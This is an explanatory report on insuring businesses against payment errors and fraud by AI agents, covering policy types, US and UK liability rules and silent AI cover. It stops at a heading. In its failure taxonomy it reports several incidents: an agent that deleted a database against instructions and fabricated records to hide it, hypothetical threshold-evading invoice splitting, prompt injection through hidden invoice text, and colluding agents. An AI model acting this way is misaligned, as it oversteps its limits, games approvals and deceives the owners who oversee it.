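# How insurers price errors and fraud by AI agents that make transactions

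## What an insurer takes on when software can spend money

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal in several steps and act through other software, for example by paying, ordering or refunding. An agent that handles money can lose it by making a mistake or being deceived, and some businesses want insurance against that. An insurer then decides whether to cover the business, on what terms and at what price, a process called underwriting.

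Suppose a wholesaler of kitchen equipment lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. A supplier emails an invoice for $40,000, and a week later sends a reminder with a second copy, numbered slightly differently. The agent mistakes the copy for a new bill and pays that too. The wholesaler would normally ask for the money back, but the supplier has just gone bankrupt. The extra $40,000 is a first-party loss, meaning a loss to the policyholder itself. Because the wholesaler is now short of cash, it delivers a set of ovens late, and a restaurant claims $15,000 for its delayed opening. Any compensation the wholesaler owes the restaurant is a third-party liability.

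Suppose the wholesaler pays $8,000 a year (the premium) for a policy that covers payment errors. All the figures here are invented. The policy pays at most $1 million (the limit), of which at most $25,000 can be for money the agent sends by mistake (the sublimit). The wholesaler bears the first $10,000 of each loss before the insurer pays anything (the deductible). So of the lost $40,000, the wholesaler bears the first $10,000, the insurer pays the next $25,000, and the wholesaler bears the last $5,000 because it exceeds the sublimit.

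A policy may also contain exclusions, which remove kinds of loss from cover. If it excluded payments that no employee had approved, the insurer would pay the wholesaler nothing. An endorsement is a document that the insurer attaches to a policy to add, remove or change cover. For a higher premium, the insurer might attach one that restores cover for unapproved payments, up to the sublimit.

### Four kinds of policy and the firms behind them

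Few businesses have bought insurance specifically to cover mistakes by AI agents. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent AI" cover, policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Several of the paper's contributors, including the lead author, work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if this market grows. Others come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers.

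Four existing kinds of policy matter most for an agent that spends money. A general liability policy covers a business for injury, property damage and certain advertising and personal harms to others. It is a poor fit for the double payment, which injured nobody and damaged no property.

A cyber policy covers losses from security breaches, data exposure and system outages. Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that coverage usually requires a breach or similar event, so a loss caused only by an agent's error may not be covered. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, Li gives an example that fits a cyber policy better, in which an agent leaks its login credentials while calling another company's service and exposes internal documents.

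A technology errors and omissions policy covers a technology supplier's liability when its product or service fails a customer. Here the policyholder would be the firm that sold the wholesaler its agent. The policy could cover that firm if the wholesaler sued it over the $40,000, but the wholesaler couldn't claim on the policy directly for its own loss.

A crime policy covers money or property lost through theft, forgery and some kinds of fraud. Nobody stole the $40,000, but if a fraudster had sent the second invoice, the wholesaler would look to this kind of policy first. How any of these policies treats an agent depends on its wording.

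The insurer collects the premiums and pays the claims. Often a managing general agent designs, prices and sells the policies on the insurer's behalf, while the insurer carries the risk. A broker works for the buyer, advising on cover and taking the application to market. Zhu reports that brokers increasingly tell clients with large AI deployments to get explicit cover instead of trusting that an older policy will apply.

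The insurer has its own insurer, called a reinsurer. Zhu expects a good deal of quota-share reinsurance for AI agents at first, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and pays the same percentage of the claims. With a 60% share, the reinsurer would pay $15,000 of the $25,000 that the wholesaler receives. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to track how much of their business depends on the same few AI models, because a fault in one model could produce claims under many policies at once.

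### Riskier buyers and less careful ones

The wholesaler has no check for duplicate invoices, while a rival uses a simple rule to block any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier within 60 days. Suppose the wholesaler can expect to claim $10,000 in an average year and the rival $2,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart, and expects to sell to equal numbers of each type, will estimate average claims of $6,000 per policy and charge $8,000 to cover its own costs too. The policy is a bargain for the wholesaler, but the rival would be paying four times its expected claims and may well not buy it. If all the careful firms decline and only the careless ones buy, claims will average $10,000 per policy and the insurer will lose money. This tendency for riskier firms to be keener to buy insurance is called adverse selection. Raising the price only makes the policy less attractive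 to careful firms.

Trout and colleagues think the danger is high with AI agents because similar-looking products can have very different safeguards. They cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted texts from similarly capable models from different companies. The results varied dramatically, apparently because the safeguards differed. This evidence concerns copyright rather than payments, but insurers face the same difficulty with payments, because nobody can tell from the outside whether an agent has a rule for catching duplicate invoices.

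Insurers may also be too trusting. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half the underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys had different respondents and questions, and Trout and colleagues grant that underwriters who choose their customers well would account for some of the gap, but they doubt this explains all of it.

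Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take less care once they are insured. Before the wholesaler bought its policy, a bookkeeper approved every payment above $5,000. Once the company is insured, the finance director raises the threshold to $50,000 to save the bookkeeper's time, and the $40,000 duplicate payment goes out without review. The deductible and the sublimit exist partly to discourage this, since they leave the wholesaler to bear $15,000 of the loss. Zhu identifies deployment, monitoring and escalation (when the agent must pass a decision to a person) as the areas where people are likely to become less careful. With an agent, each of these may be a setting that someone can change in a minute, and an insurer that asks questions once a year won't learn of the change until renewal.

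### Authority to act

The finance director changed the agent's authority, and definitions of an AI agent written for insurance also depend on authority. Trout and colleagues define agents as systems built on large language models that can take a general instruction, form a plan and act on it with little or no human oversight, for instance by placing orders or moving funds. Zhu borrows a test from the US standards agency NIST, based on whether a system can make lasting changes outside itself. A model that scores a supplier's creditworthiness is AI, but it isn't an agent if a person decides what to do with the score. Conventional automation follows fixed rules and can pay an invoice twice without using any AI.

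Zhu distinguishes information risk from action risk. Information risk is the harm that can follow from what a system writes or recommends. Action risk arises when the system carries out a decision that may itself be the loss. Zhu arranges the several steps between a chatbot and a robot as a ladder. The invoice examples are this report's own.

| Level | What the system can do | With the supplier's invoice |
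|---|---|---|
| Assistive system | Writes text and recommendations | Summarises the invoice for a clerk, who pays it |
| Tool-enabled copilot | Looks things up and prepares actions, with a person approving the important ones | Fills in the bank transfer and waits for the clerk |
| Autonomous digital agent | Carries out transactions, changes files, deals with outsiders | Checks the invoice and pays it |
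| Multi-agent system | Several specialised agents divide and delegate the work | One agent matches the invoice to the order, another pays |
| Cyber-physical agent | Acts on the physical world through robots, vehicles or building controls | A warehouse robot counts the delivery, which releases the payment |

The same model could work at any of these levels. An assistant that misreads the second invoice might tell the clerk to pay, and the clerk might notice the mistake, but an autonomous agent that misreads it would send the money itself. Removing the clerk makes losses more frequent because fewer errors get caught. The size of the possible loss depends on the agent's permissions. If the bank refuses transfers above $5,000 and daily totals above $20,000, the agent can't send more than $20,000 in a day, no matter which company made the model or how badly it performs. Zhu would therefore have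 underwriters ask what authority the business has delegated, what approvals come before an action, and which outside systems the agent can change, since they learn very little from whether the business "uses AI".

The ladder is a proposal, and Zhu acknowledges that there is no good set of claims data to test it on. A higher rank on it also doesn't always mean a larger possible loss. A team of five agents with a $500 budget ranks above one agent with access to the whole bank account, but it can lose far less money. The choice of model still matters, because a better model will presumably pay fewer invoices twice, and customers of the same provider share its faults.

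### How agents go wrong

Trout and colleagues sort the common failures of agents into four types: reliability, alignment, security and multi-agent failures.

The duplicate payment is a reliability failure, in which an agent performs inconsistently across similar tasks. The wholesaler's agent may have correctly identified the last thirty reminders and missed this one because the layout was new. Trout and colleagues give the example of Air Canada's customer service chatbot, which made up a refund policy that the airline then had to honour.

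In an alignment failure, an agent pursues a goal its developer or customer did not intend. A coding agent from the software company Replit, told to freeze all changes, deleted a live database and then fabricated about 4,000 records to hide the loss. A payment agent told to keep the approval queue short might split a $60,000 invoice into two $30,000 transfers, each below the wholesaler's $50,000 approval threshold.

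Security failures occur when an attacker exploits an agent's access. The typical method is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. An invoice could contain a notice, in white text on a white background, that the supplier has changed bank accounts. The attacker doesn't always need to hide anything. Li describes how an exposed database key for Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post to one another, let anyone who found it rewrite the posts that agents were reading and acting on. An autonomous agent exploited a flaw in the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform and within two hours could alter the platform's database, including the standing instructions for its AI.

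Multi-agent failures arise from the way agents interact, even if each works reasonably well alone. Trout and colleagues cite a study in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it a fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. A similar failure could occur with payments if a supplier's billing agent reissued an invoice every hour until the money arrived, and a wholesaler's agent paid each one. If the bank took a day to deliver the first payment, the wholesaler's agent may have sent two dozen by then.

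None of the public examples in that list involves an agent sending money to the wrong place. They show that the mechanisms are real, but give little indication of how often each would affect an agent that pays bills. The types matter to an insurer because any of them could lead to the same missing $40,000, and which policy covers the loss may depend on the cause. Finding the cause can be hard. Li reports that after OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, it was difficult to reconstruct what it had done and why. The records were sparse, and such an agent may behave differently the next time it gets the same task.

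### How much agents pay today

So far, AI agents make a tiny share of the world's payments. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days of 2025, so the agents' orders equal about five cents for every $100 of that total. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping a "three-month-old technology".

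Spending through AI agents is growing quickly. On Black Friday it was 95% higher than on the Friday before, a third of the shoppers using agents were first-time users, and some purchases topped $10,000, according to Stripe figures in Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*. The 95% figure overstates the underlying growth because people usually shop more on Black Friday than the week before.

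The card networks also see little agent commerce so far. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October 2026 that it would remain "very small" compared with the rest of Visa's business over the next four quarters, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026). Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, which would make the average agent purchase about half the size of the average online purchase.

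Consumers are more willing to take an AI agent's advice than to let it pay for them. Visa CEO McInerney drew that distinction in September, in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Survey figures in Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) are consistent with this: 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, and 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

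Business use is harder to measure. Visa expects automatic invoice payment, the wholesaler's case, to be among the first uses to catch on commercially. In a PwC survey of 308 senior US executives that Li cites, 79% said their companies were already adopting AI agents, but adopting an agent doesn't mean letting it make payments. The card and shopping figures would probably miss an agent that pays suppliers by bank transfer or one that issues refunds. Agents also buy digital services from one another's owners with small, frequent cryptocurrency payments, and counts of those payments may overstate the activity. The scale of truly autonomous commerce is harder to establish than the headline numbers suggest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026).

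McKinsey forecasts a $5 trillion market for commerce through agents by 2030. Gartner, a research firm, forecasts that agents will intermediate 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, worth more than $15 trillion. Trout and colleagues, who quote both, also mention conservative forecasts of around a hundred billion dollars. The forecasts differ partly because they count different things. A forecast of $52.6 billion by 2030, which Li quotes, is for the market in AI agents themselves, while McKinsey's is for what people and companies buy through them. An insurer can't work out from these forecasts how many payments it will be covering in three years. Zhu argues that insurers should write cover anyway, within tight limits, because buyers' expectations and the usual terms may already be set by the time there are enough claims to calculate from.

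## Work out who bears the loss before insurance

An insurer pays only for losses that stay with its policyholder. The law or a contract passes some of the losses an agent causes to a bank, a merchant or a software supplier. Four scenarios cover most of the ways an agent's owner can lose money, and the kitchen wholesaler pays out $40,000 in each.

- Scenario A: the agent makes a mistake within its permissions. It pays a supplier's duplicate invoice.
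- Scenario B: the agent exceeds its permissions. The wholesaler has told it to buy only from approved suppliers, but it orders and pays for $40,000 of mixers from a new one.
- Scenario C: an attacker deceives the agent. The attacker sends an invoice in a real supplier's name, and a prompt injection in it makes the agent pay the attacker's account.
- Scenario D: a deepfake (synthetic audio, image or video that imitates a real person) deceives a human. A fraudster on a video call looks and sounds like the finance director, and the bookkeeper approves a transfer to the fraudster's account.

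The wholesaler's bank balance falls straight away, so the wholesaler bears the loss until it finds someone who has to repay it. After a bank transfer, that could be the payee or either of the two banks. With a card, the money passes from the cardholder's bank through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the merchant's bank, and then to the merchant. Two companies that never handle the money may also be responsible: the agent operator, which runs the agent and sells access to it, and the model supplier, which provides the language model inside it.

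### Authorized but not intended

Suppose a business allows its AI agent to make payments of up to $5,000, and the agent sends $4,000 that the owner never meant to send. *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026) takes this example from Raja Hassan Fayyaz, a vice president at Shufti, who was describing a limit of the company's own product for verifying AI agents. The payment would pass the check because the agent is genuine, its owner is a verified business and the amount is within the limit, but the check can't establish whether the owner wanted it.

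A check may also pass when a thief sends the request. An agent often identifies itself with a token, a piece of data that works as a digital pass. Fayyaz acknowledged that a token alone may not distinguish the real agent from an attacker who stole it. A bank could therefore hold almost identical records of two $4,000 payments, one that an agent sent by mistake and one that a thief sent with a stolen token. Under US consumer law, the customer might bear the full loss from the mistake but only $50 of the loss from the theft.

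### Consumer accounts in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the federal rule that implements it, Regulation E, limit what consumers can lose to unauthorized electronic transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. But under Regulation E, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave an "access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized.

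The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account. A banking username and password would normally qualify. Under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who gives access to a family member or co-worker who then exceeds the authority given is fully liable until the bank learns that the permission has ended. If the same reasoning applies to software, a consumer who gives an agent a login bears the loss in scenario B as well as scenario A.

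A bank customer can lose far more when an agent makes a mistaken transfer than when a thief makes one. Suppose a thief steals a home cook's login and transfers $4,000. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the cook loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 if they report it later. If they still haven't reported it 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft, they can also lose whatever the thief takes from then on, provided the bank proves that an earlier report would have prevented it. But if the cook had given the login to an agent, and the agent sent the $4,000 by mistake, none of these caps would apply.

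It isn't obvious who "initiates" a transfer that an agent makes. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the agent can't be the person who initiates it. Perhaps the cook initiated the transfer, using the agent as a tool, or perhaps the agent's operator did, using a login that the cook supplied. The cook bears the loss on either reading. In scenario C, a third possibility is that the attacker initiated the transfer by controlling the agent. The cook gave the attacker nothing, and the commentary already protects consumers whose access device someone obtains by fraud or robbery. But this attacker only influenced software that had the login and never obtained the login itself, and the regulation doesn't address that. In scenario D, a consumer who is fooled into sending the money themselves falls outside the definition of an unauthorized transfer, since no other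 person initiated it.

The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) raises two further problems for a consumer whose agent buys 260 of something. The consumer would have to show that the purchase brought no benefit, which is difficult once the goods have arrived. Alternatively, the consumer could argue that someone fraudulently induced them to give the agent their details by promising that it wouldn't make such a purchase. That argument seems weak against an operator that honestly believed its agent worked, because a faulty product is not in itself a fraud.

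### Banks' terms and their blocks on agents

Wells Fargo's new online agreement took effect on November 24, 2026. According to the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), if a customer uses an outside AI tool, the bank may treat the tool's requests as the customer's own and may also block the tool. Under the full terms, the bank treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", even if somebody manipulated the agent's inputs, according to Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026). Customers must also keep evidence that they revoked an agent's access, and they remain responsible for its actions until they notify the bank.

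Much of this extends the bank's existing rules for people. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers solely responsible for transactions by anyone they appointed to use their account, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited that.

A bank can't use an agreement to make consumers bear more of an unauthorized transfer than Regulation E allows, and it can't increase their share because they were careless (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). So if a court decided that the attacker initiated the transfer in scenario C, Wells Fargo's wording could not remove the caps on the consumer's liability. In scenarios A and B, the bank may not need the wording, because the exception for people with access probably protects it already.

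Other banks have adopted similar terms. Citi's customers bear the loss if their agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it, according to Collins's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers. New York's financial regulator is working out how its existing consumer protections apply, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*.

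*When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that at least five large US banks block outside agents from customer accounts, and that the brokerage Charles Schwab stops Meta's Muse agent from moving money. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that banks have found agents logging in with customers' own credentials, and that many banks can't tell whether the customer directed what the agent then did. Most banks let outside software read account information but not move money, or are heading that way.

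Bank of America says it will restrict agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorize. Banks also have a commercial reason to restrict agents, which could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. The three largest holders of non-interest-bearing deposits, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, have $1.6 trillion of them. Paying 3% on that money would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings, according to an estimate in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). For an insurer, then, the restrictions are not purely a measure of how often agents lose money.

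### Card disputes and agent payments

A cardholder who disputes a purchase asks the bank that issued the card for a chargeback. That bank sends the dispute through the card network to the merchant's bank, which takes the money back from the merchant unless the merchant successfully contests the chargeback. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, its bank usually bears the loss, so the customer still has someone to claim from.

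The type of card affects the customer's rights. Debit card payments fall under Regulation E. Credit cards fall under the Truth in Lending Act, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. The Act also lets consumers dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were not what the merchant agreed to deliver, and in some cases refuse to pay the bank because of a dispute with the merchant. But a purchase isn't unauthorized if whoever made it had "apparent authority", meaning the cardholder's own conduct made them appear to have permission. A cardholder who gives an AI agent a card number to shop with has probably done that.

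Card networks typically reduce the consumer's liability for an unauthorized debit payment to zero, with some exclusions, as Benton notes. That protection doesn't cover a purchase the agent had permission to make. Suppose a home cook asks for two frying pans, but the agent orders twenty and the merchant ships them. According to *Agentic Commerce*, by Chargebacks911, a firm that sells dispute-handling services, the standard reasons for a chargeback weren't designed for a purchase that was authorized and correctly fulfilled. The cook may have to rely on the merchant's returns policy.

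Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token that ties each agent to one user. This should make it easier to prove which agent made a purchase and for whom, but it doesn't determine who pays for a mistake. In *Inside agentic commerce*, Mastercard executives Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026) imagine a customer who asks for blue pants and receives underwear because the agent followed the British meaning of the word. They ask whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the customer should put this right, and say Mastercard is working on the answer with its partners.

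Under existing card network rules, if the card's issuer has verified an online shopper through the networks' 3-D Secure system, the issuer usually bears the loss from a fraudulent purchase instead of the merchant. The purchase of the twenty frying pans involves no fraud, so that rule doesn't determine who should pay for them.

The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, hosted a debate on who should bear these losses at its annual conference in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper asked for. An enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would move the loss in scenario B from the customer to the provider. It might not change who bears the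 loss in scenario A, in which the agent stayed within its instructions but applied them badly. Even scenario B would require a reliable record of the instructions, because a customer who regrets a purchase has a reason to give a different account of them.

### Business accounts

The wholesaler can't use Regulation E in any of the scenarios, because the regulation protects accounts that individuals hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Wells Fargo's agreement therefore excludes business accounts from Regulation E's liability limits. Most business bank transfers instead fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has enacted.

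Under Article 4A, a business and its bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a device that confirms each payment. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss, even if nobody at the business authorized the payment. The bank bears the loss instead if the business proves that the culprit was neither someone it trusted with payments nor someone who got access through a source it controlled. This exception probably doesn't help the wholesaler in scenario C, because the attacker worked through its own agent.

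The rule on duplicates is more promising for scenario A. If the bank failed to follow a procedure for catching errors that it had agreed with the wholesaler, the wholesaler wouldn't have to pay for a duplicate that the procedure would have caught. But few banks would recognise two invoices with different numbers as duplicates. For scenario B, the wholesaler should give its limits to the bank as well as to the agent. A bank that ignores a customer's written restriction on payments can lose the protection of Article 4A, but it has no reason to know what the wholesaler typed into the agent's settings.

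In scenarios C and D, the money is in a fraudster's account, possibly under the name of a real supplier. The bank that receives a transfer may rely on the account number even if the name doesn't match, unless it knows about the mismatch. The real supplier hasn't been paid. In scenario C, the wholesaler usually still owes it $40,000, although a court may reduce the debt if the supplier's carelessness helped the fraudster.

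### The UK's rules on deceived payers

The UK treats some deceived payers much more generously. In an authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster persuades the victim to send the money, as in scenario D. Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse victims up to £85,000 per claim for domestic transfers, less an excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so the firm that gave the fraudster an account also loses money. The firms can refuse to reimburse a grossly negligent victim, unless the victim was vulnerable.

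The rules cover consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. If the wholesaler were a British firm of that size, it could recover most or all of its loss in scenario D. It would get nothing in scenarios A and B, which involve no fraud. Scenario C is uncertain, because the rules describe a fraudster who deceives the customer, and here the fraudster deceived the customer's software. An insurer selling the same policy in both countries would therefore expect a very small British firm to bear less of its deepfake losses than an American one.

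### Contracts that nobody read

The wholesaler may want to cancel the order for mixers in scenario B on the ground that no human agreed to it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes that difficult. It allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person who deals with it. Forty-nine states have adopted this 1999 model law, and New York has its own statute.

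Section 14 leaves the content of the contract, including the effect of mistakes, to ordinary contract law. The wholesaler might be able to escape the order if the new supplier knew or should have known that it was an error, for instance because it was for 2,000 mixers from a small shop. The Act's own right to undo an error covers an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program and gets no chance to correct it. It doesn't fit an error by the buyer's own program. In their official comments, the drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce agents that act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

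Major merchants now say in their terms that a purchase by an authorized agent counts as the customer's purchase, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers*.

A company can also be bound by what its own agent tells customers. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site stating that the airline did not give bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

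In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

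The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. It concerned false information that a person relied on, whereas in scenarios A to C an agent makes the payment itself. The tribunal had no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and it didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from a software supplier. The case suggests that a merchant could be liable when its agent wrongly promises a refund, but it offers little guidance on who bears the wholesaler's $40,000 loss.

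### Agent operators and model suppliers

The wholesaler's contract with the agent's operator probably limits what the wholesaler can recover. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits and other knock-on losses. If the wholesaler pays $6,000 a year for its agent, such a cap would limit its recovery to that amount, even if it proved that the agent was defective. Courts sometimes set a cap aside, for instance after fraud or gross negligence.

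An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and software suppliers often give one for claims that their product infringes a copyright or patent. The wholesaler would find an indemnity for payments sent in error far more useful, but would have to negotiate for it. The model supplier usually has a contract only with the operator, with a separate cap on liability. The wholesaler could sue the model supplier for negligence, but US courts often reject such claims when the only harm is financial.

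For the wholesaler, assuming US law and the $6,000 cap, the likely results are:

| Scenario | After a bank transfer | If it had paid by card | Claim on the agent operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: duplicate invoice | The supplier owes the money back but is bankrupt; the bank owes nothing unless it skipped an agreed check | Reasonable grounds for a dispute; the supplier's bank may bear the loss | Up to $6,000 if the agent fell short of what the contract promised |
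| B: unapproved purchase | The new supplier keeps the money if the contract stands; the wholesaler keeps the mixers | Weak grounds, because the supplier delivered what the agent ordered | Up to $6,000, with a broken instruction as evidence |
| C: hidden instructions | The fraudster has the money; the banks owe nothing if they followed the agreed procedure | Grounds for a dispute if no goods arrived | Up to $6,000 if the operator promised protection against such attacks |
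| D: deepfake call | The fraudster has the money; the bank acted on a genuine approval | Grounds for a dispute if no goods arrived | Nothing, because the agent did not cause the loss |

These results determine how much the wholesaler would ask an insurer to pay. In scenario B, if the wholesaler can resell the mixers for $25,000, it has lost $15,000, or $9,000 if the operator pays the full $6,000. In scenario C it may have lost the whole $40,000. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but the cap in the operator's contract would still limit recovery from the operator to $6,000.

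## Read existing policies for AI cover and exclusions

The kitchen wholesaler had several insurance policies before it had an AI agent, and most of them probably don't mention AI. If they cover losses the agent causes, that cover is called silent AI cover. These policies treat a loss caused by an agent like the same loss from any other cause, so a policy that doesn't cover a bookkeeper paying an invoice twice won't cover the agent doing it either. Disputes are harder when a clause assumes a human, for example by referring to an "employee" or an "intruder", because nobody knows how the clause applies to an agent until there is a claim.

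### Silent cyber cover came first

Insurers faced the same problem with hacking. Suppose a hacker had switched off a warehouse's heating in winter, and the pipes had frozen and burst. The insurer might well have paid under a property policy that covered burst pipes and didn't mention hackers, although it had never charged for that risk. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), insurers began to confront this "silent cyber" cover about twenty years ago and responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies.

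In the US, much of the change came through the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that most general liability insurers build on. Carlton Fields' *Standard CGL Policy Form Adds Data Breach Coverage Exclusion* records that ISO introduced an exclusion for the disclosure of confidential data in May 2014. At Lloyd's, a July 2019 bulletin required policies written there either to grant cyber cover expressly or to exclude it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). The rule applied first to damage to policyholders' own property, then to liability and reinsurance. The Lloyd's Market Association wrote model clauses for its members, ranging from full cover to full exclusion. Some exclude cyber losses but restore limited cover.

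Lyons expects AI to follow the same pattern, but faster. But when ISO took cyber losses out of general liability policies, businesses could buy a cyber policy instead. For AI, Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, looked for a standalone policy to replace the cover building contractors may be losing and found none from an admitted (state-licensed) insurer. Specialist insurers do sell some new AI policies, but a contractor can't assume that one of them will replace the lost cover.

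### General liability policies

A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays what the policyholder legally owes for bodily injury or property damage. Coverage B pays for listed personal and advertising injuries, such as libel, invasion of privacy and copying someone else's work in an advertisement. Both parts require a claim by someone else, so neither can pay for the wholesaler's own $40,000 loss, whether the agent paid a duplicate invoice, exceeded its authority or followed a prompt injection.

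The restaurant's $15,000 claim for its delayed opening is a third-party claim, but a general liability policy probably still wouldn't cover it. Property damage means physical injury to tangible property or the loss of its use. PropertyCasualty360's *Comparison Of The 2007 ISO-CGL Forms With The 2013 ISO-CGL Forms* (2013) explains that electronic data doesn't count as tangible property, and lost profit is even less tangible. The restaurant might argue that it lost the use of its kitchen, but the standard form excludes loss of use that results from a delay in performing a contract, unless something was physically damaged.

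An agent can still cause the kind of harm this policy was designed for. In scenario B, the agent bought $40,000 of mixers from a supplier nobody had approved. If the wholesaler resells them and one gives a cook an electric shock, the cook's claim is for bodily injury. Under a silent policy, the insurer would treat that claim like one for any other faulty product.

### Cyber policies

Most cyber policies pay after a specific security event, such as an attack that takes down a server or an employee's theft of company data. They cover costs such as ransom payments, lost income, investigations and system recovery, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Many also cover income lost in an outage that no attacker caused. Neither the duplicate payment in scenario A nor the unapproved order in scenario B involves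 an attack or an outage.

Scenario C comes closer, because an attacker hid instructions in an invoice. The insurer would have to decide whether that amounts to unauthorized access, malicious code or neither. The attacker never logged in to anything and only sent a document the agent was supposed to read. A policy that covers unauthorized *use* of a computer system gives the wholesaler a better argument than one that covers only unauthorized access.

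Even if the wholesaler wins that argument, the basic cyber cover may pay to investigate the attack but not to replace the $40,000, because stolen money usually falls under a separate crime section or a crime policy. If the hidden instructions had made the agent email the wholesaler's customer list to the attacker, the cyber policy would fit the loss much better, because insurers designed it for exposed data.

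The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re distinguishes between attacks that use AI, which a cyber policy may cover, and liability arising from AI, which it often doesn't cover. If the wholesaler's AI agent wrote something defamatory about a supplier, the supplier's claim would probably fall outside the cyber policy, even though software caused the problem.

### Technology errors and omissions policies

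The agent's operator may have a technology errors and omissions policy, which pays when a customer claims that a product or service failed because of a mistake or neglect. This helps the wholesaler indirectly, because an insured operator is more likely to be able to pay for a loss its agent causes.

If the wholesaler sued the agent's operator over the duplicate invoice, the operator's insurer would owe at most $6,000 in damages, plus legal costs, because the wholesaler's contract with the operator caps liability at that amount. If the operator has a $25,000 deductible, its insurer might pay nothing. The cap would have the same effect in scenarios B and C, but the wholesaler would have to prove in B that the agent broke a clear instruction, and in C that the operator should have protected the agent against hidden instructions.

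Some operators might promise more than a court would award, such as a refund for every mistaken payment. Errors and omissions policies commonly exclude liability that a business has only because it promised more than the law requires, so a small operator with a generous guarantee could have to pay the refunds entirely itself.

These policies also usually cover only claims made while they are in force. If the operator's insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal, the operator can lose cover for an unreported mistake its agent made the year before. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that some insurers are excluding AI-related errors from these policies, while others attach endorsements that expressly cover them. The law firm warns that such an endorsement can also narrow the policy if the insurer then pays only for the situations the endorsement lists.

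### The three ISO forms

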